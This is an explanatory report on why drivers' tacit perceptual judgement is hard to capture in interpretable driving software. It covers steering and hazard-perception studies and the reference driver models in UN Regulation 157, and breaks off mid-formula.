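# Why human drivers' tacit perceptual judgement is hard to match with interpretable computer systems

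## What does it mean that drivers know more than they can say?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words. Driving is a common example. Experienced drivers judge traffic quickly and usually well, but few could explain in detail how they do it. This matters to engineers because a conventional program consists of explicit instructions, and somebody has to know what to write. Developers of driverless cars have largely got round this by building software that learns from examples, but a person cannot easily read how such software reaches a decision. Many people conclude that a driving system can be either understandable or capable, but not both.

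### A left turn across traffic

In *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Levy and Murnane (2004) asked which kinds of work people would keep as computers improved. They picked out the left turn across oncoming traffic as something computers would not soon do. Where traffic drives on the right, a driver turning left at a plain green light has to find a gap in the oncoming cars. Engineers call this an unprotected left turn. Levy and Murnane could hardly imagine anyone discovering the rules that would reproduce what the driver does.

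*Task Analysis of Intersection Driving Scenarios* (2006), which Battelle prepared for the Federal Highway Administration, splits seven manoeuvres at a four-lane city junction into small tasks, each with something to see, judge and do. Its table for a left turn on a yellow light has 34 entries, though some recur from one stage of the turn to the next. A driver weighs about six main things in a left turn, and somebody could write at least a rough instruction for each.

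| What the driver weighs | A possible instruction | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The signal | On green without an arrow, give way to oncoming traffic | Very little |
| People in the crosswalk | Do not turn while anyone is in it or about to step in | Who is "about to" |
| The gap | Go if the turn will be over well before the next car arrives | Reading distance and speed by eye; how much counts as "well before" |
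| The oncoming driver's intention | On yellow, go if the oncoming car is stopping | Whether a slight slowing means stopping |
| The car behind | Do not brake hard if it is close | How close is too close at this speed |
| A view blocked by a van | Creep forward until the lane is visible | How far to creep, and when to give up |

Judging the gap is the easiest part of the turn to express as arithmetic. If the oncoming car is *d* metres away and travels at *v* metres per second, it arrives after *d/v* seconds. The driver may go if *d/v* > *t* + *m*, where *t* is the time the turn takes and *m* is a safety margin. A car 80 metres away arrives in 5.8 seconds at 50 km/h and in 4.4 seconds at 65 km/h. Drivers judge the gap without doing this calculation, and they sometimes get it wrong. The Federal Highway Administration lists misjudged gaps as the most common cause of crashes in this turn, ahead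 of drivers looking at the oncoming traffic and failing to see it.

Battelle's researchers also scored each task for effort, on scales from 1 to 7 that they adapted from a chart for helicopter pilots. Judging a safe gap from the speed, distance and traction of oncoming traffic scores 6 for mental effort. Converting miles into kilometres scores 7, and keeping in lane scores 1. The scores are the researchers' own judgements and aren't based on measurements of drivers. Even so, the order differs from how hard the tasks are for a machine, since any pocket calculator can convert miles into kilometres, while keeping in lane takes a camera and a good deal of software.

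Battelle's researchers assumed a clear view in their analysis because, on their reading of earlier work, drivers respond to an obstructed one in ways too varied to be practical to model. Engineers who write test scripts for driverless cars can make a similar simplification. In *Unprotected left turn with yield and traffic light evaluation scenario*, from the software vendor Foretellix's documentation, the car under test meets a single approaching vehicle, waits for it to cross and then completes the turn. Waiting is always right when there is only one oncoming car, so the engineers don't have to specify the smallest acceptable gap.

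### Polanyi's remark and Autor's paradox

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, built *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) on the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Someone who follows a pointing finger looks at the object but relies on the finger to find it. Polanyi argued that people recognise a face, or their own raincoat among twenty others, by similarly relying on details they are not attending to, which is why they cannot report them. On this account, a driver judging a gap attends to the gap and relies on visual cues that she never notices as such.

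Polanyi had good grounds for holding that people often cannot list what they rely on, but weaker grounds for holding that they never could. A person can usually shift attention to the finger, and someone who picks out a raincoat may well be able to point at the sleeve and say that *this* shape gives it away.

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor applied the remark to machines, arguing that programmers cannot write instructions for a process that nobody explicitly understands. Tasks that people find effortless may therefore be hard to automate, while tedious ones such as bookkeeping are automated early. He called this Polanyi's paradox and described two ways round it. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until the task needs no judgement, for example by adding a left-turn signal that holds back oncoming cars at a junction. Or they can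 use machine learning, in which software infers a pattern from many examples, so nobody has to state it.

### Three readings of "cannot say"

"Drivers cannot say how they do it" may mean that nobody has explained it yet, that drivers themselves cannot explain it, or that nobody can explain it in a usable form. People who argue about readable driving software tend to switch between these meanings, which lead to different conclusions.

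Drivers can put some of what they know into words, even though it isn't in the rule book. In Pittsburgh, when the light turns green, a driver turning left often goes first and the oncoming driver allows it. The blog post *Of human action but not design* (2018) contrasts this custom, the Pittsburgh left, with the Pennsylvania driver's handbook, which requires the left-turner to give way. *Best Rules Are Those You Can't Write Down*, an article from the American Institute for Economic Research, quotes a good two-sentence description of the custom. Newcomers find it baffling because nobody has told them about it. A programmer who had heard of it could add it to a planner as one more rule, though a company might not want its cars to break the written law.

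Other knowledge that drivers cannot put into words can sometimes be described by someone else, and experiments have recovered some of it. The Battelle researchers note that many driving tasks become automatic with practice and then take less attention than they did for the learner. An instructor can still name the steps that a veteran no longer notices. Many workers who sort day-old chicks by sex, a favourite example of wordless skill among philosophers, learned with the help of diagrams that they later stopped needing. A machine may also not need the cues that a driver uses. A person has to judge an oncoming car's speed from how it looks, whereas radar measures it.

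The strongest reading is that nobody can put what drivers know into a usable form. Polanyi also gave an example of this in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), a surgeon's grasp of how the organs lie in the body. A stack of a thousand thin cross-sections would fix the position of everything, but it would not give a student that grasp, because the student would still have to put the slices together in imagination. One can reply that the slices do describe the arrangement in full, in a form that a computer could easily take in even though a student cannot.

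So whether a description is "usable" depends on who has to use it. A trained driving network is a complete written specification of how to drive in a certain manner, but it consists of millions of numbers or more, which a computer can execute and a person cannot follow. An interpretable system needs a description that both can use. If some necessary part of driving has no such description, an interpretable system that drives well is impossible in principle. If the knowledge is only unwritten, or only hidden from the driver, the obstacle is the labour and ingenuity needed to describe it. A driver's silence when asked how she chose the gap is compatible with all three possibilities, so it is poor evidence that no such description exists. Battelle's remark about blocked views comes closer to supporting that claim, but it concerns what was practical for one study in 2005.

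### How the forecast fared

In *The Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2014) called Levy and Murnane's book by far the best thinking on the subject at the time, then described how Google's driverless-car project, Chauffeur, began to overturn its conclusion about driving within a few years. Google had announced in 2010 that its cars were driving themselves in ordinary traffic, with people on board to take over. Levy and Murnane did acknowledge in their opening chapter that the boundary between human and computer work shifts as computer science advances.

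The left turn took longer to automate than driving in general. In 2017 Gill Pratt, the head of the Toyota Research Institute, expected that perfecting it would take another five to ten years, according to a *Boston Globe* report excerpted in the blog post *Avoiding Left Turns* (2017). Pratt attributed the difficulty to having to predict what other people are thinking. Waymo, the company that grew out of Chauffeur, trained its cars specifically for unprotected turns, according to Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike*. In December 2025 Wittes (2025), in *The Situation*, wrote about taking a driverless Waymo from San Francisco to a lunch in Palo Alto, mainly as a joke about being the sort of person who writes about it. One passenger's trip doesn't show that the cars are safe, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that only people can drive in traffic.

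The mistake was to conclude that no computer would make the left turn because nobody could find the rules for it. Karen Levy (2021), a sociologist who studies truck drivers and a different Levy, observed that being able to define a task clearly matters less now that machine learning exists. Nobody had to find all the rules for the left turn to build driverless cars, so the cars' success doesn't show whether anyone could. Machine learning also left engineers with software whose workings nobody had written down.

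Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, thinks his field has drawn too general a lesson from such successes. In a 2021 column for Communications of the ACM, he accepted that learning from data was the right approach to tacit skills such as recognising faces, but objected that researchers now apply it where explicit knowledge is already available. He cited work in which a system learned to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle's rules are simple. He also reported, on what he called anecdotal evidence, that companies convert their own operating procedures into data so that software can learn the procedures from it. He traced much of the worry about interpretability to learning from raw data, because when a system forms its own internal representations, there is little reason to expect a person to understand its reasoning.

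The objection fits driving rather well, because people invented the traffic lights, lane markings and rights of way at a junction and wrote down what they mean. A system that has to learn from video that red means stop is learning something its makers could have programmed in. If Kambhampati is right, some of the opacity of driving systems comes from engineers' preferences and would remain even if drivers could explain everything. His remedy is less certain than his diagnosis. He concedes that combining learned and explicit knowledge in a principled way is an open problem, and drivers sometimes do not act on the explicit knowledge, as the Pittsburgh left shows.

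### What is inside a driving system

Driving software has three jobs. *Perception* detects what is around the car, *prediction* forecasts what those things will do, and *planning* chooses the car's path and speed. In the left turn, perception might output "car, 80 metres away, 50 km/h", prediction "at the junction in 5.8 seconds unless it slows", and planning "wait".

A *modular system* keeps these jobs in separate parts that pass readable results to each other. After a near miss, an engineer can open the list of detected objects and see whether the motorcycle was on it. Engineers train an *end-to-end system* as a whole, from sensor data to the car's path, and it need not contain any such list. Many designs mix the two approaches. Planners differ in a similar way. Engineers write the search method for a *rule-based planner* and the penalties it minimises, while a *learned planner* makes its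 choices using a network trained on driving data or by trial and error.

An *interpretable system* is one whose actual decision steps a person can read and follow. An *opaque system* is one whose decision steps are learned numbers that a person cannot read directly. A modular system can be interpretable at one stage and opaque at the next. For example, a modular car may use an opaque network for perception, so an engineer can read the word "cyclist" in the network's output without knowing why the network produced it.

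A readable stage in a driving system makes a suspected fault easier to check and fix. Sam, who writes the newsletter *Apperceptive*, noted that the cars of Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, avoided left turns across traffic in San Francisco where they could, and blamed the prediction stage. On this account, driverless cars forecast traffic largely by extending each vehicle's current motion into the future, so they almost never predict a large enough gap to turn. A human driver expects the oncoming car to slow down a little. Sam is an outsider and gives no data, so the diagnosis may be wrong about Cruise. But the suspected step is simple enough to describe in a sentence, so an engineer with access to the software could check it and change it.

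Reading a system's steps is different from receiving an explanation afterwards. If the planner contains the rule "wait if the gap is under six seconds" and the gap is 4.4 seconds, anyone who reads the rule can see why the car waits. Now suppose that an opaque network makes the car wait and a second program, trained to describe driving, displays "waiting for oncoming car". That may be true, but the network may instead have reacted to a shadow on the crosswalk, and the displayed sentence may be only what people usually say in such a scene. A *faithful explanation* names what actually caused the decision, which a plausible explanation may fail to do. Human drivers also give reasons after the fact, and if much of their skill is tacit, those reasons may not be faithful either.

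### The claim in three parts

The belief that a driving system cannot be both understandable and capable combines three claims: drivers rely on unspoken judgement, written rules miss that judgement, and systems that capture it are opaque. Each claim could be true without supporting the conclusion. Drivers may depend on a cue that a car with radar doesn't need. Rules may miss something only because nobody has written it down yet, and a system may be opaque because its makers never tried to build a readable one. The trade-off is unavoidable only if all three claims are true of the same part of driving and nobody can describe that part in a form that both a computer and a person can follow.

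Anyone who talks of "capturing" drivers' judgement also assumes that it is worth capturing, and often it is. But when David Hurwitz and Christopher Monsere tracked people's eyes in a driving simulator in Oregon, between 5 and 11 percent of those turning left never looked for pedestrians in the crosswalk, as Streetsblog USA reported in 2013. Software that reproduced those drivers' behaviour perfectly would also fail to check for pedestrians.

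## What do drivers see and do without being able to explain it?

Drivers are poor at reporting what they rely on, so psychologists usually take away part of what a driver sees or feels and watch what goes wrong. Some of the clearest results concern manoeuvres so routine that most drivers would not think they needed explaining.

### Changing lanes without a view of the road

To move one lane to the right, a driver turns the wheel right, which points the car towards the new lane. She then has to turn the wheel about as far to the left of centre, which points the car back along the road, before straightening it.

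In 2002 Guy Wallis and his colleagues asked people to change lanes in a driving simulator with the picture switched off. The drivers made the first steering movement but left out the return, so the simulated car ran off the road on the side of the new lane, according to *Sensorimotor Basis of Motor Vehicle Control* (Xu, 2016), a thesis from Wallis's laboratory at the University of Queensland.

The geometry explains why the return matters. Let *ψ* be the angle between the car and the road, *y* the car's sideways position and *δ* the angle of the steering wheel. At a steady speed *v*, and for small angles,

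d*ψ*/d*t* ≈ *kδ* and d*y*/d*t* ≈ *vψ*,

where *k* depends on the car and its speed. The wheel therefore controls the car's sideways acceleration, not its sideways speed. Centring the wheel leaves the car pointing wherever it already points, and only an equal turn the other way brings *ψ* back to zero. At 45 km/h, a car that is still pointing 5 degrees off the line of the road drifts sideways at 1.1 metres a second and crosses another 3.5-metre lane in just over three seconds.

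Drivers who leave out the return behave as though turning the wheel slid the car sideways and centring it stopped the slide. Steven Cloete and Wallis proposed in 2009 that drivers picture the wheel this way. They had found a similar error when people swerved round an obstacle. That manoeuvre takes three steering movements, but drivers made only two when they couldn't see the road.

In experiments published in 2007, Wallis's group also asked people to produce the steering movements for a lane change and for a corner. The participants made much the same movement for both, although a corner needs only one turn of the wheel and a lane change needs two. They were demonstrating the movements rather than describing them, but this was still a direct test of their understanding, and they failed it. A program that copied their movements would have steered a car off the road.

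An earlier study had suggested the opposite. In *Precognitive control* (1985), Godthelp blocked drivers' vision for a second at the start of a lane change to test how much they depended on seeing the road continuously. Xu reports that they did about as well as with a full view, even when the interruption lasted up to three seconds. But Godthelp's drivers could see how they had done as soon as their view returned. When Wallis showed his own drivers the outcome of each attempt, they too learned to complete the manoeuvre after several tries. Other researchers have attributed his drivers' failure without this feedback to the length of the blackouts. Xu replies that nobody can complete a normal lane change in two seconds, so a short blackout never tests the whole manoeuvre.

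A simulator also fails to reproduce the forces a driver feels. Wallis's group tried a simulator on a moving platform in 2007, and the drivers still left out the return. However, such a platform mostly tilts the driver and gives only a weak version of a real car's sideways push.

Xu therefore took 17 drivers to a test track in a Toyota Camry. An experienced driver in the passenger seat worked the pedals and held the speed near 45 km/h. The participant wore glasses that could turn opaque, changed lanes on a signal and said "OK" when the manoeuvre felt complete. The glasses stayed shut until the car was back at the start, so nobody saw the result. Xu measured how far the car's heading came back:

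return ratio = (largest heading angle − final heading angle) / largest heading angle.

A full return scores 1 and no return scores 0. Without vision, the drivers averaged 0.16 in a fixed simulator before the track test. In the car, still without vision, they averaged 1.06, about the same as with their eyes open. Back in the simulator afterwards, they averaged only 0.31.

Results varied widely around the average. In the car, a typical driver's return ratio had a standard deviation of 0.46 across blind attempts, compared with 0.18 with vision. Drivers knew that a return was needed, but not how large it should be. The error also isn't universal, since Xu had screened 41 people in the simulator and excluded 10 who already made at least half of the return there. He suspected that word of the experiment had spread around the university after years of similar studies.

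Xu proposes that a driver expects to feel two opposite pushes during a lane change. In a simulator the driver doesn't feel the first push, which may suppress the second steering movement. The peak sideways force on the track was around 0.2 *g*, which people can easily feel. The experiment could not separate the inner ear's contribution from the pressure of the seat and seatbelt. The test lanes were also only 100 metres long, which made some drivers steer more sharply than they would on a road.

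Wallis's simulator results suggest that drivers have no correct steering plan they could carry out from memory, let alone describe, though they don't show that drivers must see the road to complete a lane change. A driver seems to start the manoeuvre and then steer until it looks or feels right. When she can neither see the road nor feel the car move, she has only her memory of the manoeuvre to rely on, and that memory is wrong. It was also hard to correct through practice. Xu's drivers had just made ten blind lane changes that were correct on average, but when they returned to the simulator they mostly made the old mistake again.

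Other evidence on how much people learn from felt motion is mixed. *Internal models in active self-motion estimation* concludes that people can learn from felt motion alone how a vehicle responds to steering, even when the response changes from one trial to the next. However, its participants were told how they had done after each trial. A rival experiment with a joystick found biased steering, but its platform moved at a nearly constant speed, which the inner ear hardly registers.

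Some kinds of visual information are not enough either. In *When flow is not enough*, Xu and Wallis (2018) gave drivers a display that contained only *optic flow*, the streaming pattern that the surroundings make as a person moves through them. The drivers still left out the return steering movement, although Xu's thesis reports that people could judge their heading accurately from such a display. They could apparently see which way they were pointing but did not use that information to steer.

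None of this makes a lane change hard to program, because an engineer who knows the geometry can write down both steering movements, even though drivers can't describe them.

### Steering by a near point and a far point

If drivers don't plan the return, something else has to produce it. One well-known proposal is that they steer by two places on the road, a near point that shows where the car is in its lane and a far point that shows which way the road is about to go. Dario Salvucci and Rob Gray turned this into a formula in 2004. In words,

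rate of turning the wheel = *a* × (drift of the far point) + *b* × (drift of the near point) + *c* × (angle to the near point),

where the angles are measured from the direction the car is pointing and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. If both points hold still and the near one is straight ahead, the wheel stays where it is.

To change lanes, Salvucci and Gray's simulated driver picks a near and a far point in the new lane. The near point is now off to the right, so the steering formula turns the wheel right. As the car swings across, both points drift to the left of its nose, and the same formula turns the wheel back without a separate instruction to do so. Xu notes that the simulated lane changes resembled those of human drivers.

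Experimenters have tested the idea by hiding parts of the road, and *Steering bends and changing lanes* (Okafuji, Mole and colleagues, 2018) summarises the results. When people can see only the near road, they stay close to their line but steer jerkily, because they correct each error after it has happened. When they can see only the far road, they steer smoothly but drift out of position. However, Cloete and Wallis argued in 2011 that the display's slow refresh rate heavily affected the results of one of the founding experiments.

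A formula can steer like a person without describing how the person steers. Okafuji and colleagues make this point, and their experiment supports it. Twenty people drove a simulator along bends and through lane changes while the researchers masked the road edges, the moving texture of the ground, or both, in the near or far part of the scene. The road edges mattered a great deal, but the texture also helped across the scene as a whole, which a model using only two points in the scene could not account for. People seem to use several overlapping sources of information and to manage when one is missing. Two points may therefore be too few to explain how a real driver steers on an unmarked road, even if they are enough for a simulated driver on a clearly marked one.

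In a bend, drivers' eyes repeatedly follow a piece of the passing road for a fraction of a second and then jump ahead. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Steering Through Curves*, Otto Lappi of the University of Helsinki found that these small movements let drivers predict the car's path, and that drivers do not notice making them. *Humans use Optokinetic Eye Movements to Track Waypoints for Steering* has since reported the same movements, both on a test track and in a simulator, in drivers who were given no instructions about where to look. Roessling and Fajen (2025), in *The role of spatial knowledge in guiding high-speed steering*, say that relatively little is known about how far drivers also steer from memory of a road's shape.

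### Time to contact from a growing image

A driver closing on a slower car needs to know how long she has before she hits it. She could divide the distance by the closing speed, but the eye measures neither directly. In 1976 the psychologist David Lee pointed out that this time can be estimated from the image of the car ahead.

An object of width *W* at distance *D* fills an angle of about *θ* = *W/D* at the eye. If the gap closes at speed *v*, the angle grows at the rate *Wv/D*². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

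*τ* = *θ* / (d*θ*/d*t*) = *D/v*,

which is the time to contact, known as tau. The width has cancelled out, and the driver needs to know neither the distance nor the speed. Suppose the car ahead is 1.8 metres wide and 40 metres away, and the gap is closing at 10 metres a second. Its image fills 0.045 radians (2.6 degrees) and grows by 0.01125 radians a second. The ratio is 4 seconds, as it should be.

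Tau is a cue that few drivers could name, but scientists can state it in one line and a camera can compute it. It gives the exact time to contact only if the closing speed stays constant. If the car ahead is braking at 4 metres per second squared while the driver holds her speed, contact comes after 2.6 seconds, not the 4 that tau gives. To allow for this, she would have to notice the growth of the car's image speeding up, or see the brake lights and know what they mean.

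It is also uncertain how much people rely on tau. Lee showed what information is available to drivers, but finding out how they use it takes separate experiments. If they used tau alone, an object's size would not affect their judgement of when it will arrive. But in experiments that Patricia DeLucia published in 1991, people sometimes judged that a large, distant object would reach them before a small, near one that was due first.

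### What a driver gets from one glance

Both cues concern where the car is going, but drivers also have to recognise that something is wrong, and they can do it from a very brief view. In *Perceiving the Roadway in the Blink of an Eye*, Wolfe, Fridman and colleagues (2017) showed 27 people short road videos and asked which of two pictures came next. People began to do better than guessing with 100 milliseconds of video, and improved with more. The researchers cautioned that looking at the road for a tenth of a second is not enough to drive safely.

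MIT News' *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards* describes an experiment in which Benjamin Wolfe and colleagues at MIT measured how much video people need to spot danger. They collected about 500 dashcam clips, roughly half of which led to a collision or a near miss. The hazards included moose running into the road, toppling trucks and sheets of ice flying off car roofs. The other clips showed similar roads where nothing went wrong.

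Each of the 49 participants sat at a large screen with a toy steering wheel and pedals. They saw a burst of visual noise, a snippet of video, and then more noise, which stopped them from examining an after-image. They pressed the brake if they had seen a hazard and the accelerator if they hadn't. The first snippet lasted 750 milliseconds. Each right answer made the next snippet slightly shorter, and each wrong answer made it slightly longer, so the length settled near the minimum that person needed. In a second test, they turned the wheel left or right to show how they would avoid the hazard.

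| Age group | Video needed to detect a hazard | Video needed to choose a way round it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 25 | 220 ms | 388 ms |
| 55 to 69 | 403 ms | 605 ms |

These figures are lengths of video, though they are often mistaken for reaction times, and the headline of the MIT article encourages that reading. A participant who saw 220 milliseconds of road and then took a second to press the pedal still counted as needing 220 milliseconds. *Seeing the truck, but missing the cyclist*, which used the same collection of clips, measured viewing time rather than reaction time because viewing time isolates the perceptual part of the task. For the whole response, MIT News cites other studies in which drivers who were already watching the road took about 1.5 seconds from first detecting a hazard to physically avoiding it. A car at 50 km/h covers 3 metres in 220 milliseconds and 21 metres in 1.5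 seconds.

Subtracting the first column from the second also doesn't give a "decision time", because the second test showed participants a different stage of the event. It used only clips in which the right response was to swerve, and it stopped each clip when the driver who had filmed it began to react. Still, participants clearly needed more video to choose a way round a hazard than to detect it. As Wolfe says, a driver has to know about the shoulder on one side and the car in the next lane on the other.

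### Why nobody can simply list the hazards

A moose is a hazard at the edge of the road but not in a field. Rosenberg, McGlashan and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Ad hoc categorization of hazards is no slower than basic level categorization* to argue that "hazard" is a different kind of category from "moose" or "truck". Hazards have no particular look in common and are grouped only by what they might do to a given driver in a given place. Psychologists call this an ad hoc category. Another example is things to take out of a burning house, which could include a passport and a cat.

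Rosenberg and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 16 people as they watched dashcam videos, and checked for each moment whether the recordings could distinguish videos with a hazard from videos without one. Dangerous scenes tend to contain more movement, so they subtracted whatever the amount of movement in the picture could explain. The recordings began to carry information about the hazard 142 milliseconds after it appeared. Earlier studies had found figures of 150 to 250 milliseconds for ordinary categories of objects and scenes, which suggests that people don't need extra time to identify an object first and then work out whether it matters.

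A difference in brain activity at 142 milliseconds is fast, but it does not mean that the person has recognised a hazard by then. Part of the difference might reflect a sudden change in the scene that the measure of movement missed. The sample was small, and the comparison with ordinary categories seems to rest on other people's experiments. Rosenberg and colleagues also describe Wolfe's 400 to 600 milliseconds as reaction times, which exaggerates the contrast with their own figure.

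Even so, such speed would help explain why drivers find hazards hard to put into words. If a driver judges that something matters as soon as she recognises it as a moose, she has no time to notice herself reasoning from one judgement to the other.

The moose example shows that a programmer needs more than a list of dangerous objects. A rule has to refer to a relation: the object is near the road, or moving towards it, and will get there at about the same time as the car. A programmer can write that rule for the moose, but other cases need different treatment, such as a moose behind a fence, a moose that has stopped and is looking at the headlights, or a ball that matters because a child may be running after it. Each case has a reason that can be described, but it is difficult to write rules for them all because new ones keep arising.

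In *When do real road hazards become predictable?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) cut four 360-millisecond excerpts from each of 174 dashcam videos of collisions and near-collisions. The earliest came two seconds before the first visible sign of an impending collision, the next half a second before it, the third when that sign appeared, and the last just before the filming driver responded. Twenty-four licensed drivers clicked where they thought a hazard was most likely. They were more accurate with each later excerpt, and improved most between two seconds and half a second before the first sign.

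These results suggest that in many real cases most of the useful information appears before the danger is obvious, but later than some theories of hazard perception imply. According to those theories, good drivers foresee collisions several seconds ahead. However, the drivers in the experiment saw only a third of a second of video each time. Someone who had been following the same traffic for a minute might have noticed earlier that one car was being driven oddly.

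### What experience adds

Hazard perception tests are meant to measure this skill. In a typical test, the viewer watches film shot from behind the wheel and responds as soon as a hazard develops. Learner drivers in Britain have to pass one. Unlike Wolfe's method, these tests usually score reaction time, so a low score may mean that the candidate saw the hazard late or that she saw it but did not think it worth responding to.

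The second explanation seems to account for much of the difference between beginners and experienced drivers. *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response* cites many video studies in which young novices spotted hazards about as early as experienced drivers but then took longer to respond. When a person responded depended more on how risky she judged the hazard to be than on when she first saw it. On this evidence, beginners mostly see the same hazards as experienced drivers but don't grasp what they mean.

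Eye-tracking results are somewhat different. Anuj Pradhan and colleagues recorded whether drivers looked at the parts of a scene that mattered for its risks, such as the edge of a parked truck that might hide a pedestrian. *Age-related changes in visual exploratory behavior in a natural scene setting* reports that novices' gaze showed they had recognised the risk in 26 percent of cases, compared with 40 percent for young experienced drivers and 70 percent for older drivers. The two sets of findings are compatible if novices do well once a hazard is visible but badly when they have to anticipate where one might appear. Anticipating hazards seems to depend more on knowledge than on quick eyesight, and it seems teachable, since an instructor can tell a learner to watch the front of a parked truck.

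*Analysis of hazard perception characteristics based on driving behavior* reports from earlier research that experienced drivers pick up more cues and judge the riskiness of the whole scene, while novices tend to consider one thing at a time. This may be part of why experienced drivers explain their judgements badly. "It looked wrong" is a fair description of a judgement based on many small cues at once.

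Knowing where danger comes from and detecting it quickly are different abilities, so drivers can gain the first through experience and eventually lose some of the second with age. Horswill, Marrington and colleagues (2009), in *What factors account for age-related decline in hazard perception ability of older drivers?*, gave a video test to 118 Australian drivers aged 65 and over. Responses slowed with age, and much of the slowing was associated with poorer contrast vision and a smaller *useful field of view*, the area a person can take in at a glance. Pradhan's older drivers knew where to look, yet their fatality rate was no lower than that of the younger drivers. Wolfe's older participants needed nearly twice as much video as the younger ones to detect a hazard.

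### Miles that nobody remembers

Many drivers have arrived home with no memory of the last part of the trip, and people often offer this as proof that skilled driving needs no awareness. The philosopher David Armstrong described a long-distance truck driver who "comes to" and realises that he has been driving for some time without being aware of it. Daniel Dennett replied in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that the driver may have been aware of the road all along but kept no memory of it.

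The missing memory fits both accounts, and it is difficult to test this while she is driving, because asking the driver what she is aware of makes her aware of it. Either way, she must have been looking at the road and correcting her course throughout, because a person can steer without looking for a second or two, but not for ten kilometres. Xu describes experiments from 1967 in which John Senders and colleagues let drivers see the road only intermittently. The drivers slowed down to compensate, and if the experimenters fixed a higher speed, the drivers needed to look more often.

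Forgetting limits what an engineer can learn by asking drivers. After an uneventful trip, a driver will describe the few moments that stood out and say very little about the thousands of small corrections in between.

### Where the judgement goes wrong

*The Effects of an In-vehicle Collision Warning System on Older Drivers' On-road Head Movements at Intersections* reviews research linking inattention to delayed reactions, following too closely and wandering within the lane. Older drivers also tend to check fewer places before turning at a junction, and a driver who does not turn her head will miss a car coming from the side, however sharp her mind is. Drivers who are busy with a purely mental task, such as a conversation, often stare at the centre of the road and keep to their lane more steadily than usual, so their lane-keeping makes them seem to be driving better even though they are distracted.

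Drivers misjudge the speed of oncoming vehicles because they have to judge it from small differences in how fast an image grows. In the left turn described earlier, an oncoming car 1.8 metres wide and 80 metres away has an image 1.3 degrees across. That image grows by 0.22 degrees a second if the car is doing 50 km/h, and by 0.29 if it is doing 65 km/h. The driver has to tell these rates apart in a short look to know whether she has 5.8 seconds or 4.4. A motorcycle 0.8 metres wide, at the same distance and doing 50 km/h, also takes 5.8 seconds to arrive, but its image grows by only 0.10 degrees a second, which is harder to see. A car with radar avoids the problem by measuring the closing speed directly.

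Drivers also differ from one another. In Xu's real-car test, average return ratios without vision ranged from 0.76 for one driver to 1.39 for another, so some people finished still pointing towards the new lane and others overshot. In Song and Wolfe's study, where drivers clicked correlated moderately (0.52) with where a separate group of 30 drivers had looked while watching the same videos. Clicks on the same excerpt were most scattered two seconds before the first sign of trouble and drew together as it approached, so drivers agreed least when foresight would be most valuable. The 24 who did the clicking were 19.7 years old on average, and more experienced drivers might agree sooner.

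## Can a driver's judgement be captured in a formula?

Drivers differ from one another, look in the wrong places and misjudge speeds, but an authority deciding whether to approve an automated car still needs a standard of human driving to compare it with. Engineers therefore write *reference driver models*, which are formulas for how a careful human would react.

Two such models appear in UN Regulation 157, which the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted in 2021 as the first global regulation for approving automated driving. It covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while a person stays ready to take over, at first at up to 60 km/h and now at up to 130 km/h. These cars have to handle danger at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver, and an annex includes the two models as guidance on what such a driver could do. An engineer simulates a dangerous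 situation with the model controlling the car. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the crash counts as preventable, and the automated car has to avoid it too.

The annex covers three situations: another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead (a *cut-in*), leaves the lane and reveals something slow or stationary (a *cut-out*), or brakes suddenly. Most of the research is about cut-ins.

### A careful driver in a few numbers

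Both models are meant to represent a competent and careful driver, but researchers usually use that name only for the older one, which this report calls the careful-driver model. In a cut-in, the simulated driver doesn't react until the car in the next lane strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, but brakes only if the *time to collision*, the quantity that tau estimates from a growing image, is below 2 seconds. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 *g*, or about 7.6 metres per second squared, and the driver never steers.

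Suppose the automated car is travelling at 90 km/h (25 metres a second) and a car in the next lane, travelling at 54 km/h (15 metres a second), starts to move across. The closing speed *v* is 10 metres a second. To avoid a crash, the simulated driver has to slow to the other car's speed before the gap runs out. From the moment the other car leaves its wandering zone, she needs a gap of

*v*(0.4 + 0.75) + [0.6*v* − *j*(0.6)³/6] + (*v* − 0.3*b*)²/2*b*,

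where *b* is her full braking of 7.59 metres per second squared and *j* is the rate at which it builds up, 12.65 metres per second cubed. The first term is the distance the gap shrinks before she brakes, which is 11.5 metres. The second is the distance it shrinks while her braking builds up, 5.54 metres, by which time the closing speed has fallen to 7.7 metres a second. Getting rid of the rest at full braking takes another 3.93 metres. She therefore needs 9.5 metres to match speeds and 21 metres in all. If the gap is any shorter, the model counts the crash as unpreventable, unless the gap is so short that the faster car draws alongside before the two paths cross.

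The simulated driver also starts braking rather late. If the other car moves sideways at 1 metre a second, the simulated driver brakes 1.5 seconds after the movement begins. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, is only 0.85 metres from the line, so by then it is almost 0.7 metres into the simulated driver's lane.

Anyone can follow these steps, but people don't always describe them in the same way. UNECE gives the driver 0.4 seconds to judge the risk. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) defines the same stage by distance, as the time the other car takes to move a further 0.72 metres sideways. The two versions agree only if that car is moving sideways at 1.8 metres a second. At half that speed, the driver in the second version takes twice as long to judge the risk.

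### A driver who anticipates

Mattas and colleagues work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, where they designed the second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model. Its simulated driver attends to where the other car is heading, not to how far it has already strayed. She sees a possible collision if

*d*ₛ/*u* < (*d* + *L*)/*v* + 0.1,

where *d*ₛ is the sideways distance between the two cars, *u* is the other car's sideways speed, *d* is the gap ahead and *L* is the combined length of both cars. The left side is the time until the other car is in her path. The right side is roughly the time until she would have passed it completely. If it will get there first, she checks the gap.

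The model then gives the gap two danger scores between 0 and 1. The *proactive* score rises if she couldn't stop comfortably should the other car brake as hard as possible. The *critical* score rises if she would struggle even to match its present speed. This is the "fuzzy" part, since in fuzzy logic a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" can be partly true. In metres per second squared, her braking is

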